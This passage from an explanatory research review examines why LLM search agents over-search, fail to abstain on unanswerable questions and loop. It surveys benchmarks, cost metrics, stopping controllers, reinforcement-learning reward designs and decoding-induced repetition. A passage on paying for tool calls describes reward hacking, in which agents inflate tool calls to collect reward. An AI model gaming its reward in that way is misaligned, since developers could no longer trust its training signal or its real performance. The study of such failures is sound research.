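v × (p<sub>search</sub> − p<sub>answer</sub>) > c

Here p<sub>search</sub> is the probability of a correct final answer if the agent continues searching, and p<sub>answer</sub> is the probability if it answers now. v is the value of a correct answer, and c is the extra cost of continuing.

In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) measured both sides of this inequality by running a DeepSeek model repeatedly from the same saved point in a question, sometimes making it answer immediately and sometimes allowing up to three more searches. On 400 test questions, allowing more searches raised the success rate from 69.4% to 73.6% and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. In one of their pricing examples, a million tokens cost $1 and an additional correct answer is worth $0.20. The extra tokens then cost about $0.0058 per question and the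 extra accuracy is worth about $0.0084, so searching is worth the money on average, though it wouldn't be if tokens cost twice as much.

But the average gain from searching is a poor guide to the gain on any single question. On a larger set of 1,632 questions, the gain had a standard deviation of 21.4 percentage points. When a model forecast its own chances of answering correctly with and without searching, its predictions of the gain were worse than assuming the average every time. Statistical predictors did little better than the average, even with 1,100 training questions, and explained less than 2% of the variation. In another test, the model answered twice and searched only if the two answers differed. This saved some tokens, but not enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

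The cost is also hard for a model to estimate because it depends on how long the results are, on prices the model may not know, and on what the user wants. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) point out that a quick answer may be enough in casual conversation, while legal research can require exhaustive coverage.

Looking only one search ahead can also mislead an agent. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that the best policy may be to accept an immediate loss for the chance of being better informed later. An agent does this when it looks up a film's director to find the director's birthplace. It therefore has to estimate the value of everything the next search might lead to, which is harder than estimating the value of that search alone.

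### Questions that have no answer

Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University tested whether models recognise when searching can't help. They assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these ask about things nobody knows yet, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar meaning and length, so that differences in results would be less likely to come from the topic or the wording.

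Nine models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, answered the questions with and without a search tool. They included OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, Kimi-K2, two sizes of Llama and two versions of Qwen3-235B. Each model could make up to 10 searches per question, and each search returned three passages from Wikipedia. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Abstention meant declining to answer, asking for clarification or pointing out the flaw in the question.

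Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from about 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. So search made most of the models a little worse at abstaining, but even without it they answered nearly half of the unanswerable questions.

The individual cases show how a search can do harm. Without a search tool, a small Llama model responded to "Who was playing when the shooting started?" by asking which shooting the user meant. After one search turned up a plausible answer, it named the band that was on stage during a 2004 shooting at an Ohio nightclub, even though the question was too vague to answer.

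Documents seldom mention that something is unknown. Only 13–22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained *negative evidence*, such as a statement that the answer is uncertain or that the question rests on a mistake. The six models in this part of the study abstained 89–99% of the time when they found only negative evidence, and 16–20% of the time when they found only documents that seemed to support an answer. This comparison uses whatever evidence the models happened to retrieve, so part of the gap may exist because some questions are more obviously unanswerable than others.

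Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns that always ended with the same test questions. After a series of answerable questions, the model was less likely to abstain when it should have. After a series of unanswerable ones, its abstention rate stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Some agents almost never abstain. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), researchers changed the search tool so it could refuse a query and explain why. Search-R1, one of the small agents whose very long runs were described in the previous section, still abstained at most 0.8% of the time.

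### Tokens Per Correctness

Accuracy alone doesn't show what each correct answer cost. Xie and colleagues therefore introduced *Tokens Per Correctness* (TPC), which divides the total cost of all responses by the number of correct ones. A correct abstention counts as a correct response, and a lower score is better. The cost of each response is

cost = generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches

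Suppose an agent answers ten questions and gets seven right. For each question, it generates 300 tokens, reads 4,000 input tokens and makes 3 searches, so the weighted total per response is 300 + 1,000 + 1,500 = 2,800. The ten responses total 28,000, and dividing by seven gives a TPC of 4,000. If the agent instead reads 12,000 tokens and makes 10 searches per question but still gets seven right, each response totals 8,300 and the TPC almost triples, to about 11,857.

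A high score doesn't always mean waste. If the second agent had answered all ten questions correctly, its TPC would still have been 8,300, and many users would accept that for three more correct answers. The weight on searches is also questionable. The weights are based on GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.60 per million output tokens and a price of $5 per thousand searches. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, far more than the weight of 500. TPC is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating a bill.

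The clearest evidence of over-search comes from an experiment in which researchers raised o4-mini's limit on search turns from 0 to 19. Overall accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on answerable questions and the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones.

| Maximum search turns | Overall accuracy | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
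| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.80% | 7,666 |
| 15 | 60.25% | 8,720 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at around seven searches. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3% over the whole range. Between 3 and 19 turns, the resources used per correct response (TPC) almost doubled, while overall accuracy fell by 0.8 points, about ten questions. A drop that small could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the extra turns didn't help than that they did harm. The model used its built-in search tool in this experiment, so these TPC figures are not comparable with the others in the study.

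More reasoning had a similar effect. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its TPC from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by only half a point, to 74.6%, and correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. Reasoning also uses tokens, so the increase in TPC doesn't come entirely from extra searches.

Poor search results also raised TPC. When six models searched a noisy collection of web pages instead of Wikipedia, their average TPC was 3.6 times as high, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.3 points. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase in TPC to additional searches. *DeepStress* (2026) also found that agents built on GPT models generally searched more as the documents got worse, especially at high reasoning effort. Most specialised open models in that study changed their behaviour little.

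Xie and colleagues also estimated how many searches were unnecessary. For each correct response, they removed searches from the end of the run to find the fewest the model needed to answer correctly. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. Both averages are below one, so a large part of this over-search consisted of a single needless lookup, which is a different problem from a run that continues for dozens of searches.

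### Prompts that allow "I don't know"

The study tested four remedies that require no training. One prompt warned the model that the question might be unanswerable, and another added examples of good abstentions. In the third, the model first judged whether the question could be answered. The fourth left the prompt unchanged and added ten artificial documents per question to the search collection, each explaining why such information might be unavailable. The table shows averages for six models.

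| Remedy | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples in the prompt | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Judging the question first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Artificial negative evidence | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

A warning of only a couple of sentences raised correct abstention by ten points and cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter. Those gains were worth the small loss of accuracy, although some models lost more. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.3% to 65.8%. Even with the best remedy, the models answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The artificial documents helped little, perhaps because they ranked too low in the search results to reach the models.

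### Sufficient evidence in long searches

Larger and newer models also keep searching long after they stop finding new evidence. In the six-model study from the previous section, Liu and Zhu had human labels for which documents were relevant to each question. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches, depending on the model, found no relevant document that was new to the run. The useful searches came early. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. The researchers estimate that stopping every run after 20 searches would have kept 86–92% of each model's correct answers.

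A failed search can still rule out a possibility, so those figures don't mean that four out of five searches were mistakes. Between 48% and 64% of the runs that gave wrong answers never found a document containing the right one, and an agent that hasn't found one has good reason to keep searching. Liu and Zhu therefore describe much of the long tail of searches as rational persistence after failed retrieval. These runs needed better queries, and stopping earlier would have saved money without correcting their answers.

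Some models are better than others at abandoning a bad idea. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) compared runs by two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When GPT-5.5 did better, it tended to drop a failed guess and return to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for the same weak guess. The paper's hypothetical example is a user describing a small ramen shop near Tokyo station. If both agents wrongly guessed a well-known chain, GPT-5.5 would discard that guess, but Claude Opus 4.7 would keep searching for the chain.

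In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) tried to correct both problems from outside the agent. They first asked seven research agents for an answer at each step. Most were almost as accurate after several rounds as at the end, but GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch kept improving gradually. The team then added a controller that checks how many of the latest documents are new, how many of the question's requirements the evidence covers, and how much the queries are changing. It can let the agent continue, suggest a substantially different query, or make the agent answer.

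On a set of difficult questions called BrowseComp-Plus, the controller reduced searches by an average of 14 per question and raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Tongyi DeepResearch improved most. Its searches per question fell from 77.8 to 33.6, and its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 47.9%. One agent that had been stopping too early searched more with the controller. But the controller runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the improvement for weaker agents may come from a stronger model's suggestions rather than from better stopping. BrowseComp-Plus also lists each question's requirements, which an ordinary user's request would not do.

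*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) makes the test of sufficient evidence more explicit. It breaks a question into the separate facts needed to answer it and stops the search once a small model has found support for every one. Roh and Han tested it on two agents built on Qwen2.5 models, with a limit of eight rounds. The 3-billion-parameter agent used all eight rounds on 78–88% of questions. When a model generated the list of facts from the question alone, HALT reduced this agent's rounds by 2–18%, depending on the dataset, with little change in accuracy. With a perfect list from the dataset's labels, the reduction was 20–45%, so much of the difficulty lies in knowing in advance what evidence the question requires.

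The 7-billion-parameter agent usually had the opposite problem. On 51–79% of questions, it stopped before HALT had found support for all the facts. Making it continue in those cases raised its accuracy on HotpotQA by seven or eight points. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a similar result from the SeekBench benchmark, where search agents trained by reward answered without enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. A developer who only tries to shorten searches can therefore make an agent worse.

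Other systems learn when to stop. Park, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Stop-RAG*, trained a separate controller on complete runs to estimate whether stopping or continuing would be more valuable. The controller did better than either a fixed number of searches or prompting a language model to decide when to stop. *MetaRAG* (2026) trains the agent itself, so that its choice to search or answer matches its assessment of whether the evidence is sufficient. The trained agent in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) stops when it judges its evidence sufficient, and it reached its limit of 20 rounds on fewer than 5% of questions. However, the evidence can be incomplete even when an agent is confident that it is sufficient.

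### Recognising a useless search without stopping

An agent may correctly judge its search results useless and still keep searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes failed without warning and returned paragraphs about unrelated questions. After each result, they asked the agent in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so that the question could not influence the run. When the tool failed on every search, all seven agents whose judgements they recorded called its results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven went on to answer at most 7% of the questions and kept searching on the rest until they ran out of steps.

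Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the point where more searching had stopped helping on 284 questions, and answered only one of them unprompted. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right, using what it remembered from training. Some of this persistence was understandable, because the basic prompt left out the eight-step limit and the rule that unanswered questions counted as wrong. But giving the agents more information mostly changed when they stopped, and they still didn't reliably act on their own judgements of the results when deciding to stop.

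The agents easily recognised the unrelated paragraphs. When the failed results were on the right topic but lacked the answer, the agents called them useless 76–97% of the time. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) argues that agents judge such material poorly because they tend to justify their own earlier actions, and reports better filtering when a separate context does the judging. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent may misjudge a plausible page and also fail to act on its judgement of an obviously useless one.

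Zhang and colleagues then had the harness block further searches and require an answer after five consecutive results that the agent judged useless. This rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%, averaged over tests in which the tool worked, failed throughout or failed for part of the run. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence, but it still used all its steps on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. The rule raised its success rate from 40% to 51% when the tool failed throughout. The threshold of five suited this experiment because a broken tool recovered after at most three failures or not at all. If a tool took longer to recover, the same rule could make an agent stop searching just before a useful result arrived.

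## How training by reward encourages extra searches

Agents search too much partly because of how they learned to search. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the successful attempts. *Search-R1* (2025) applied this method to models with a search engine and produced the small agents whose longest run reached 186 rounds. Its reward depends on the final answer, so extra searches don't reduce it.

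### One reward for the whole run

A single round of training goes like this:

1. The model answers the same question several times, often between 5 and 16. Its choices are partly random, so the runs differ in their searches and answers.
2. A program compares each final answer with a reference answer and gives the run a reward *r*, for example 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how well the run did compared with the others on the same question:

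   A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The program then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it wrote in runs with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others. The adjustment skips the search results because the model didn't write them.

This version of the method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose the model answers a question four times and is right twice. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct run has an advantage of +1 and each wrong run −1. Every word in a run gets that run's advantage. If a correct run found the answer with its first search and then made two pointless ones, all three searches get +1. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026)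 calls this credit conflation, and *PiCA* (2026) lists redundant queries among the steps that such rewards wrongly credit. Conversely, a good search gets −1 if the run ends in a wrong answer.

This mistake alone would not make useless searches more common. A search that makes no difference should occur about as often in failed runs as in successful ones, so over many questions its credit and blame should roughly cancel out. But searching does help on average, so the model learns to search more, including where it doesn't help. The reward doesn't penalize extra searches, so the cost *c* in the previous section's stopping rule is zero, and a search is worth making if it has even a tiny chance of improving the answer.

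Training also rewards some searches that were unlikely to help. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked 9,000 training questions against the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many of these studies use. That copy lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of the questions. The model still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once during training, probably from memory in many cases. On 866 of them, some runs were right and others wrong, so the training rewarded whatever searches the correct runs happened to include.

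### What the training curves show

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) reports how a model's searching changed when training rewarded only its answers. Early in training, some runs answered without searching, but by step 50 (a step is one adjustment of the model) almost none did. The share of searches that were redundant, meaning the model had already found enough evidence, rose throughout training to nearly half.

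The 50% figure depends on how the researchers measured redundancy. They also tested finished models trained in this way, and counted a search as redundant if the model could have answered the query from memory. By that measure, only 13–16% of searches were redundant. But this measure doesn't account for what the model has already found, so an exact repeat of an earlier search can count as useful if the model couldn't have answered the query from memory. The same models searched on every question they could have answered without searching, which is stronger evidence that searching had become their default.

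However, rewarding the final answer doesn't necessarily make an agent's queries repetitive. Zhao and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B in four ways and compared each trained model's queries with those the untrained model would have written at the same points. With Search-R1's method, the overlap between newly retrieved documents and earlier ones fell from 7.9% to 4.2%. It rose with the other three methods, which also give credit to individual steps.

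One of those methods, IGPO, rewards the agent whenever a search raises the model's estimated probability of the correct answer. When the final answer is wrong, these rewards dominate the total reward, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this pushes the model to over-search. The IGPO model averaged three searches per question, compared with two for Search-R1's method, and its overlap was about 40%.

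### Paying for calls

Some developers have deliberately rewarded agents for searching. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists rewards for retrying a search and for making extra search calls. These rewards can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the designer wanted. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) describes an agent that searches for both images and text. When the agent received a reward of +1 for any tool call in one test, it called tools on nearly every question.

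The most extreme case comes from *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of models that answer chemistry questions with calculators and databases. Each question required a known set of tool calls, 3.15 on average. The researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for the share of those calls it made and did not penalize extra calls. After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them to tools it had already used. On 97% of questions, it ran out of its allowance without answering. When the researchers changed the reward so that unnecessary calls lowered the score, the model averaged about three calls and always finished.

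This is much closer to a runaway agent than anything in the SAAS curves, and it came entirely from the reward. But the remedy depended on knowing in advance which calls each question required. Developers training a search agent seldom know this, because many searches can lead to the same answer.

### Why a flat charge per search fails

Without such a list, the simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each search. Tang and colleagues tried this and got lower accuracy than with no penalty. The number of searches dropped sharply, and training collapsed at around step 250.

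For example, suppose each search lowers the reward by 0.05, and the model gets a hard question wrong four times, after 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches. The rewards are 0, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these small differences, giving the run with no searches an advantage of +1.34, compared with +1 for a correct answer in the earlier example. Training therefore strongly encourages the model to guess on the questions where it most needs to search.

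*ProMMSearchAgent* reports a milder form of the same problem. Its penalty multiplied the reward by 0.9 if the agent used any tool, and the agent became "tool-shy" and searched too little on questions that required outside knowledge.

A fixed search penalty also doesn't adjust as the model learns during training. The share of questions that the SAAS model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a search that was necessary early in training may be unnecessary later.

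### Judging each step

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, tried to reward good search decisions instead of charging for searches. Their program splits a run into steps and checks each one. If the step includes a search, the program asks the model the same query without any search results. When a second model judges that the answer matches what the agent concluded after searching, the step counts as over-search. If the step relies on memory, another check looks for errors, and a wrong step counts as a failure to search. The reward for a run is

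R = A(1 − λ<sub>f</sub>) + λ<sub>f</sub>F + λ<sub>p</sub> · A · F · (good steps / all steps)

A is 1 if the answer is correct, and F is 1 if the output has the required format; each is otherwise 0. The two λ values set the weights of the format and the bonus for good steps. Only a correct, properly formatted run can earn the bonus, so the agent gains nothing by taking a few good steps and then guessing.

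In Wu and colleagues' own tests, over-search fell from more than 27% of searches in earlier agents to 2.3%. But the check treats each query in isolation, so a second identical search can still count as a good step if the model can't answer the query without searching. The bonus also depends on the proportion of good steps, so a long run can earn as large a bonus as a short one.

### Charging only for the excess

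SAAS tries to work out how much searching each question requires from the model itself. During training, the model answers every question eight times, four times with search and four times without. The program then puts the question into one of three categories:

- **No search needed:** at least two of the four runs without search are correct.
- **Search needed:** none of the runs without search is correct, but at least one with search is.
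- **Undetermined:** anything else.

The program repeats this comparison as the model changes, so a question can move from one category to another during training. The reward for a run is then

R = F1 + S if the answer is completely correct, and R = F1 otherwise

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of the answer match the reference. S is the charge for searching, and depends on the category. If *N* is the number of searches in the run, and N<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number in any correct run with search, then

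- S = −0.05 × N if no search is needed
- S = −0.05 × max(0, N − N<sub>min</sub>) if search is needed
- S = 0 if the category is undetermined

*LightSearcher* (2025) had already penalised calls beyond the fewest used in a successful run. SAAS combines this baseline with the comparison between runs with and without search.

Suppose the question is where a film's director was born, and the model never gets it right without searching. Its four runs with search might look like this:

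| Searches | Answer | Reward for answer only | Advantage | SAAS reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1.00 | +0.70 |
| 3 | Correct | 1 | +0.58 | 0.95 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Correct | 1 | +0.58 | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| 1 | Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0.00 | −1.73 |

The fewest searches in a correct run is two, so the run with four is penalized for two extra searches. It still has a positive advantage because it found the answer, but training reinforces the shorter correct runs more strongly. The wrong run gets no credit for using the fewest searches.

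The penalty for each search matters more once the model can answer reliably. If the last run had used two searches and also been correct, both two-search runs would have an advantage of +0.90. The runs with three and four searches would have advantages of −0.30 and −1.51, so training would now make them less likely. If only the answer were rewarded, all four runs would score the same, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

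N<sub>min</sub> is only an estimate from four runs. If the model made a lucky guess after a single search in one of them, SAAS would penalise the runs in which it looked up both the director and the birthplace.

The penalty for searching also starts only after the model has learned to search. The first stage of training rewards F1 alone, and the second adds the penalty once the model's accuracy on held-out questions stops improving. For a 3-billion-parameter model, adding the penalty reduced searches from about 2 per question to fewer than 1, with a small, temporary drop in F1. When the researchers applied the penalty from the start, final accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%. When they sorted the questions into categories only once, before training, final accuracy was 42.8%.

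### What the savings cost

Tang and colleagues compared the methods on seven sets of factual questions, using two sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows average accuracy and searches per question.

| Training method | Accuracy (3B) | Searches (3B) | Accuracy (7B) | Searches (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 46.5% | 2.26 | 50.2% | 2.94 |
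| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

SAAS was more accurate than Search-R1 at both model sizes and made fewer searches. At 7 billion parameters, HiPRAG was more accurate than SAAS (49.8% against 48.7%) but made more than twice as many searches. For every thousand questions, HiPRAG gave 11 more correct answers and made 1,220 more searches. At $5 per thousand searches, the price in an earlier example, each additional correct answer would cost about 55 cents in search fees. Many users would probably pay that, so SAAS is not simply better than HiPRAG.

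Some of the searches that SAAS removed were useful. On TriviaQA, which has mostly simple factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter SAAS model matched the accuracy of its GRPO counterpart while making a quarter as many searches. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from multiple articles, the SAAS model's accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 57.6% for the GRPO model.

How much a model over-searches depends on more than the type of reward. Search-R1 also rewards only the final answer, yet at 7 billion parameters it made fewer than half as many searches as the GRPO model.

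All of these averages are between about one and three searches per question, and the SAAS setup allowed at most five per run. The study therefore explains why agents tend to search a little too much, but not why a run would reach hundreds of searches.

### Training with room for long searches

Zhao and colleagues raised the limit from 4 rounds to 32 to test whether agents would search more. Agents trained with Search-R1's method and with IGPO did, averaging about eight searches per question, but they scored about 5% lower than with the limit of four. The questions were fairly easy, and eight searches were almost always enough to answer them.

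Newer agents train on much harder questions. *Rufus-Air* allows up to 100 tool calls per run in training and 200 in testing. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, even pay their agent to search more, because a slightly different wording can determine whether their search engine finds the right page. Their agent is a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, and its bonus is

min(0.005 × number of calls, 0.15) × reward for the answer

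The bonus stops growing after 30 calls, and a wrong answer gets no bonus. A separate penalty applies when the agent repeats content. With these limits, the number of calls increased during training and then levelled off.

The finished agent averaged 54.9 calls and answered 59.8% of the questions in XBench, a test of difficult searches. A version that kept every search result in its context averaged 29.5 calls and answered 49.6%. Both had the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't explain the difference. But penalizing this agent for every search beyond the first few could have made it much less effective.

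Models can also get stuck in loops without reward training. *ModalSearcher* (2026) reports that even before any reinforcement learning, its model sometimes repeated the same or similar queries until it reached the limit on rounds when it failed to find a key clue.

The evidence on rewards comes mostly from small open models. Nong and colleagues point out that the training methods behind commercial research agents are largely inaccessible, so it isn't clear how much those agents' rewards encourage or discourage extra searches.

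### When training collapses

Training can also fail completely in a *training collapse*, when the reward suddenly drops and the model starts to produce useless output. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that four versions of Qwen2.5 trained with Search-R1's method and GRPO all collapsed within 300 steps.

Deng and colleagues trace the problem to good searches in runs that ended with wrong answers. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of these runs returned the same documents as the first search in a correct run, so training punished some searches that it rewarded in other runs. Search results also differ from the model's own writing, and the model became less confident in its next action with each round of results it read. As its confidence fell, the training adjustments became larger and more erratic, until the model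 produced nonsense. They prevented this by adding a penalty whenever training made an action less likely in a run that had done at least as well as its group's average.

An agent can collapse without searching more. In these experiments, the model's response length and rate of valid searches stayed almost constant as its confidence fell. In other collapses, the model did too little. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found that a model stopped giving answers because a missing answer scored zero, the same as a wrong one. Small penalties for skipping the search or the answer made training stable again.

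Researchers have proposed several other causes of collapse. *SearchGym* (2026) found defects such as outdated or ambiguous answers in 20.64% of Search-R1's training questions, and links these defects to Search-R1's collapse. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) attributes collapse to a growing mismatch between the model that produced the runs and the updated model that learns from them. *CIGPO* (2026) explains that a collapsed model may not recover because, once every run in a group breaks the format rules and gets the same minimum score, all the advantages are zero and nothing steers the model back. These explanations are compatible, and models may have collapsed for different reasons in different experiments.

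Users are unlikely to encounter a fully collapsed model, since developers can go back to an earlier version. Zhao and colleagues found that performance usually peaked in the first half of training.

### Faulty tools during training

Tool errors can cause a collapse that looks much more like a loop. In early versions of *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a model that wrote an incorrectly formatted tool call got an error message and could continue. After about 40 training steps, small models such as Qwen3-4B often began making many broken calls, which crashed the training.

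*Maco-RL* (2026) describes how a reward can sustain this behaviour. The model that graded the runs gave high scores even to those full of invalid calls and failed repairs. After a collapse that ended at step 97, the researchers went back to an earlier version and subtracted 0.1 for each format error. Training collapsed again by step 187, so they restarted with a stricter rule that ended a run with no reward at its first malformed call.

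Faulty tools can also damage training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested this by making tools fail at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips. Failure rates of up to 5% did little harm. At 10%, training became less stable and the finished model completed fewer tasks, even when all the tools worked again. The study doesn't report more repeated calls, so it doesn't show that training with faulty tools leads an agent to loop.

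The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes storing earlier results, retrying failed calls and switching to a backup search service to keep such faults out of training. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) excludes from training whatever the agent does after a fatal tool failure. *ModalSearcher* ends the run with a reward of 0 if the tool failed and 0.1 if the agent wrote a bad call, so an agent can score less for a fault it didn't cause than for its own mistake.

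Developers also have to choose how to treat runs that reach the limit without answering. *SynPlanResearch-R1* includes them in the group's average reward but doesn't update the model on them. This keeps training stable, but it also means the agent gets no direct penalty when it keeps searching until the harness cuts it off.

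## Why a model repeats a step it has already taken

In step 2 of the Ostrey Bridge example, the agent sent a query it had just sent and got the same five pages. Rewards that don't penalize extra searches explain why an agent searches more than it needs to, but they don't explain this repeat. Repeating a query like that almost never improves an answer, so training is unlikely to encourage it. The repeat can come from how a language model chooses its next words, or from what the harness removes from the context.

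### Greedy decoding and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running the model picks one. Under *greedy decoding*, the program always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it picks at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how strongly it favours likelier tokens. At temperature *T*, a token with probability *p* gets the weight p<sup>1/T</sup>, and the program divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to get the new probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens more, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

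Greedy decoding makes a model's output more predictable, but it also means that a model tends to make the same choice when it returns to the same situation. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They gave problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, to nine open models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They counted a response as a loop if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or word fragments at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose.

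OpenThinker3-1.5B learned by imitating the solutions of a larger model, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, it looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. A perfect imitator would loop as rarely as its teacher, so most of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops must come from something it failed to learn. It also looped far more on the hardest problems (51%) than on the easiest (13%).

### When a hard step loses to an easy one

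Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher makes progress with probability 0.7 and goes back over old ground with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every problem. The useful step differs from problem to problem, and the student can't tell which of *n* possible steps is the right one. Pipis and colleagues prove what such a student will learn. Training minimises the average loss

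−p · log q<sub>0</sub> − ((1 − p) / n) · Σ log q<sub>i</sub>

Here *p* is the teacher's probability of taking the circular step, q<sub>0</sub> is the student's, and q<sub>i</sub> is the student's probability of taking the *i*th of *n* useful steps. The loss is lowest when q<sub>0</sub> = p and every q<sub>i</sub> = (1 − p) / n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student takes the circular step with probability 0.3 and each useful step with probability 0.7 / 5 = 0.14.

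The useful steps have a combined probability of 0.7, but greedy decoding picks the single most probable step, which is always the circular one. This would happen with as few as three indistinguishable useful steps, since each would have a probability of only about 0.23 (0.7 / 3). The table shows how temperature changes the outcome if each step is a single token and the student's probabilities stay the same.

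| Temperature | Circular step | Each useful step | Five circular steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 59% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

To test this, the researchers trained a small model to navigate simple graphs. Each graph had a junction with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in only 5.5% of new graphs, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. Many of its walks went back and forth between the start and the junction until they reached the length limit.

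A higher temperature reduced the looping, but the model still couldn't reliably choose the correct branch. When the training examples sometimes explored wrong branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, while a perfect student model's would have averaged 24.6. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

### The same error at the same point

A model can also loop when none of the steps is hard to learn. The researchers trained another small model on walks that took one of the five branches at random, returned to the start if that branch was wrong, and chose at random again. A model that learned this perfectly would give every branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the errors persisted. On 80% of its return visits to the junction, it gave the highest probability to the same branch as on the visit before.

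Greedy decoding turned this slight bias into a loop. The model took its most-visited branch almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of graphs. At higher temperatures, where a slight bias matters little, it succeeded about 99% of the time. The model's second choice also stayed the same on 60% of return visits, even though greedy decoding never acted on it, so the persistence was more than the model copying its own earlier moves.

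OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times. When QwQ-32B took over at the first contradiction, it found the error in all five attempts.

Better training data can prevent this kind of loop. When the small model was trained on walks in which each branch became slightly less likely after the first visit, it never took the same branch twice under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

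### How repetition leads to more repetition

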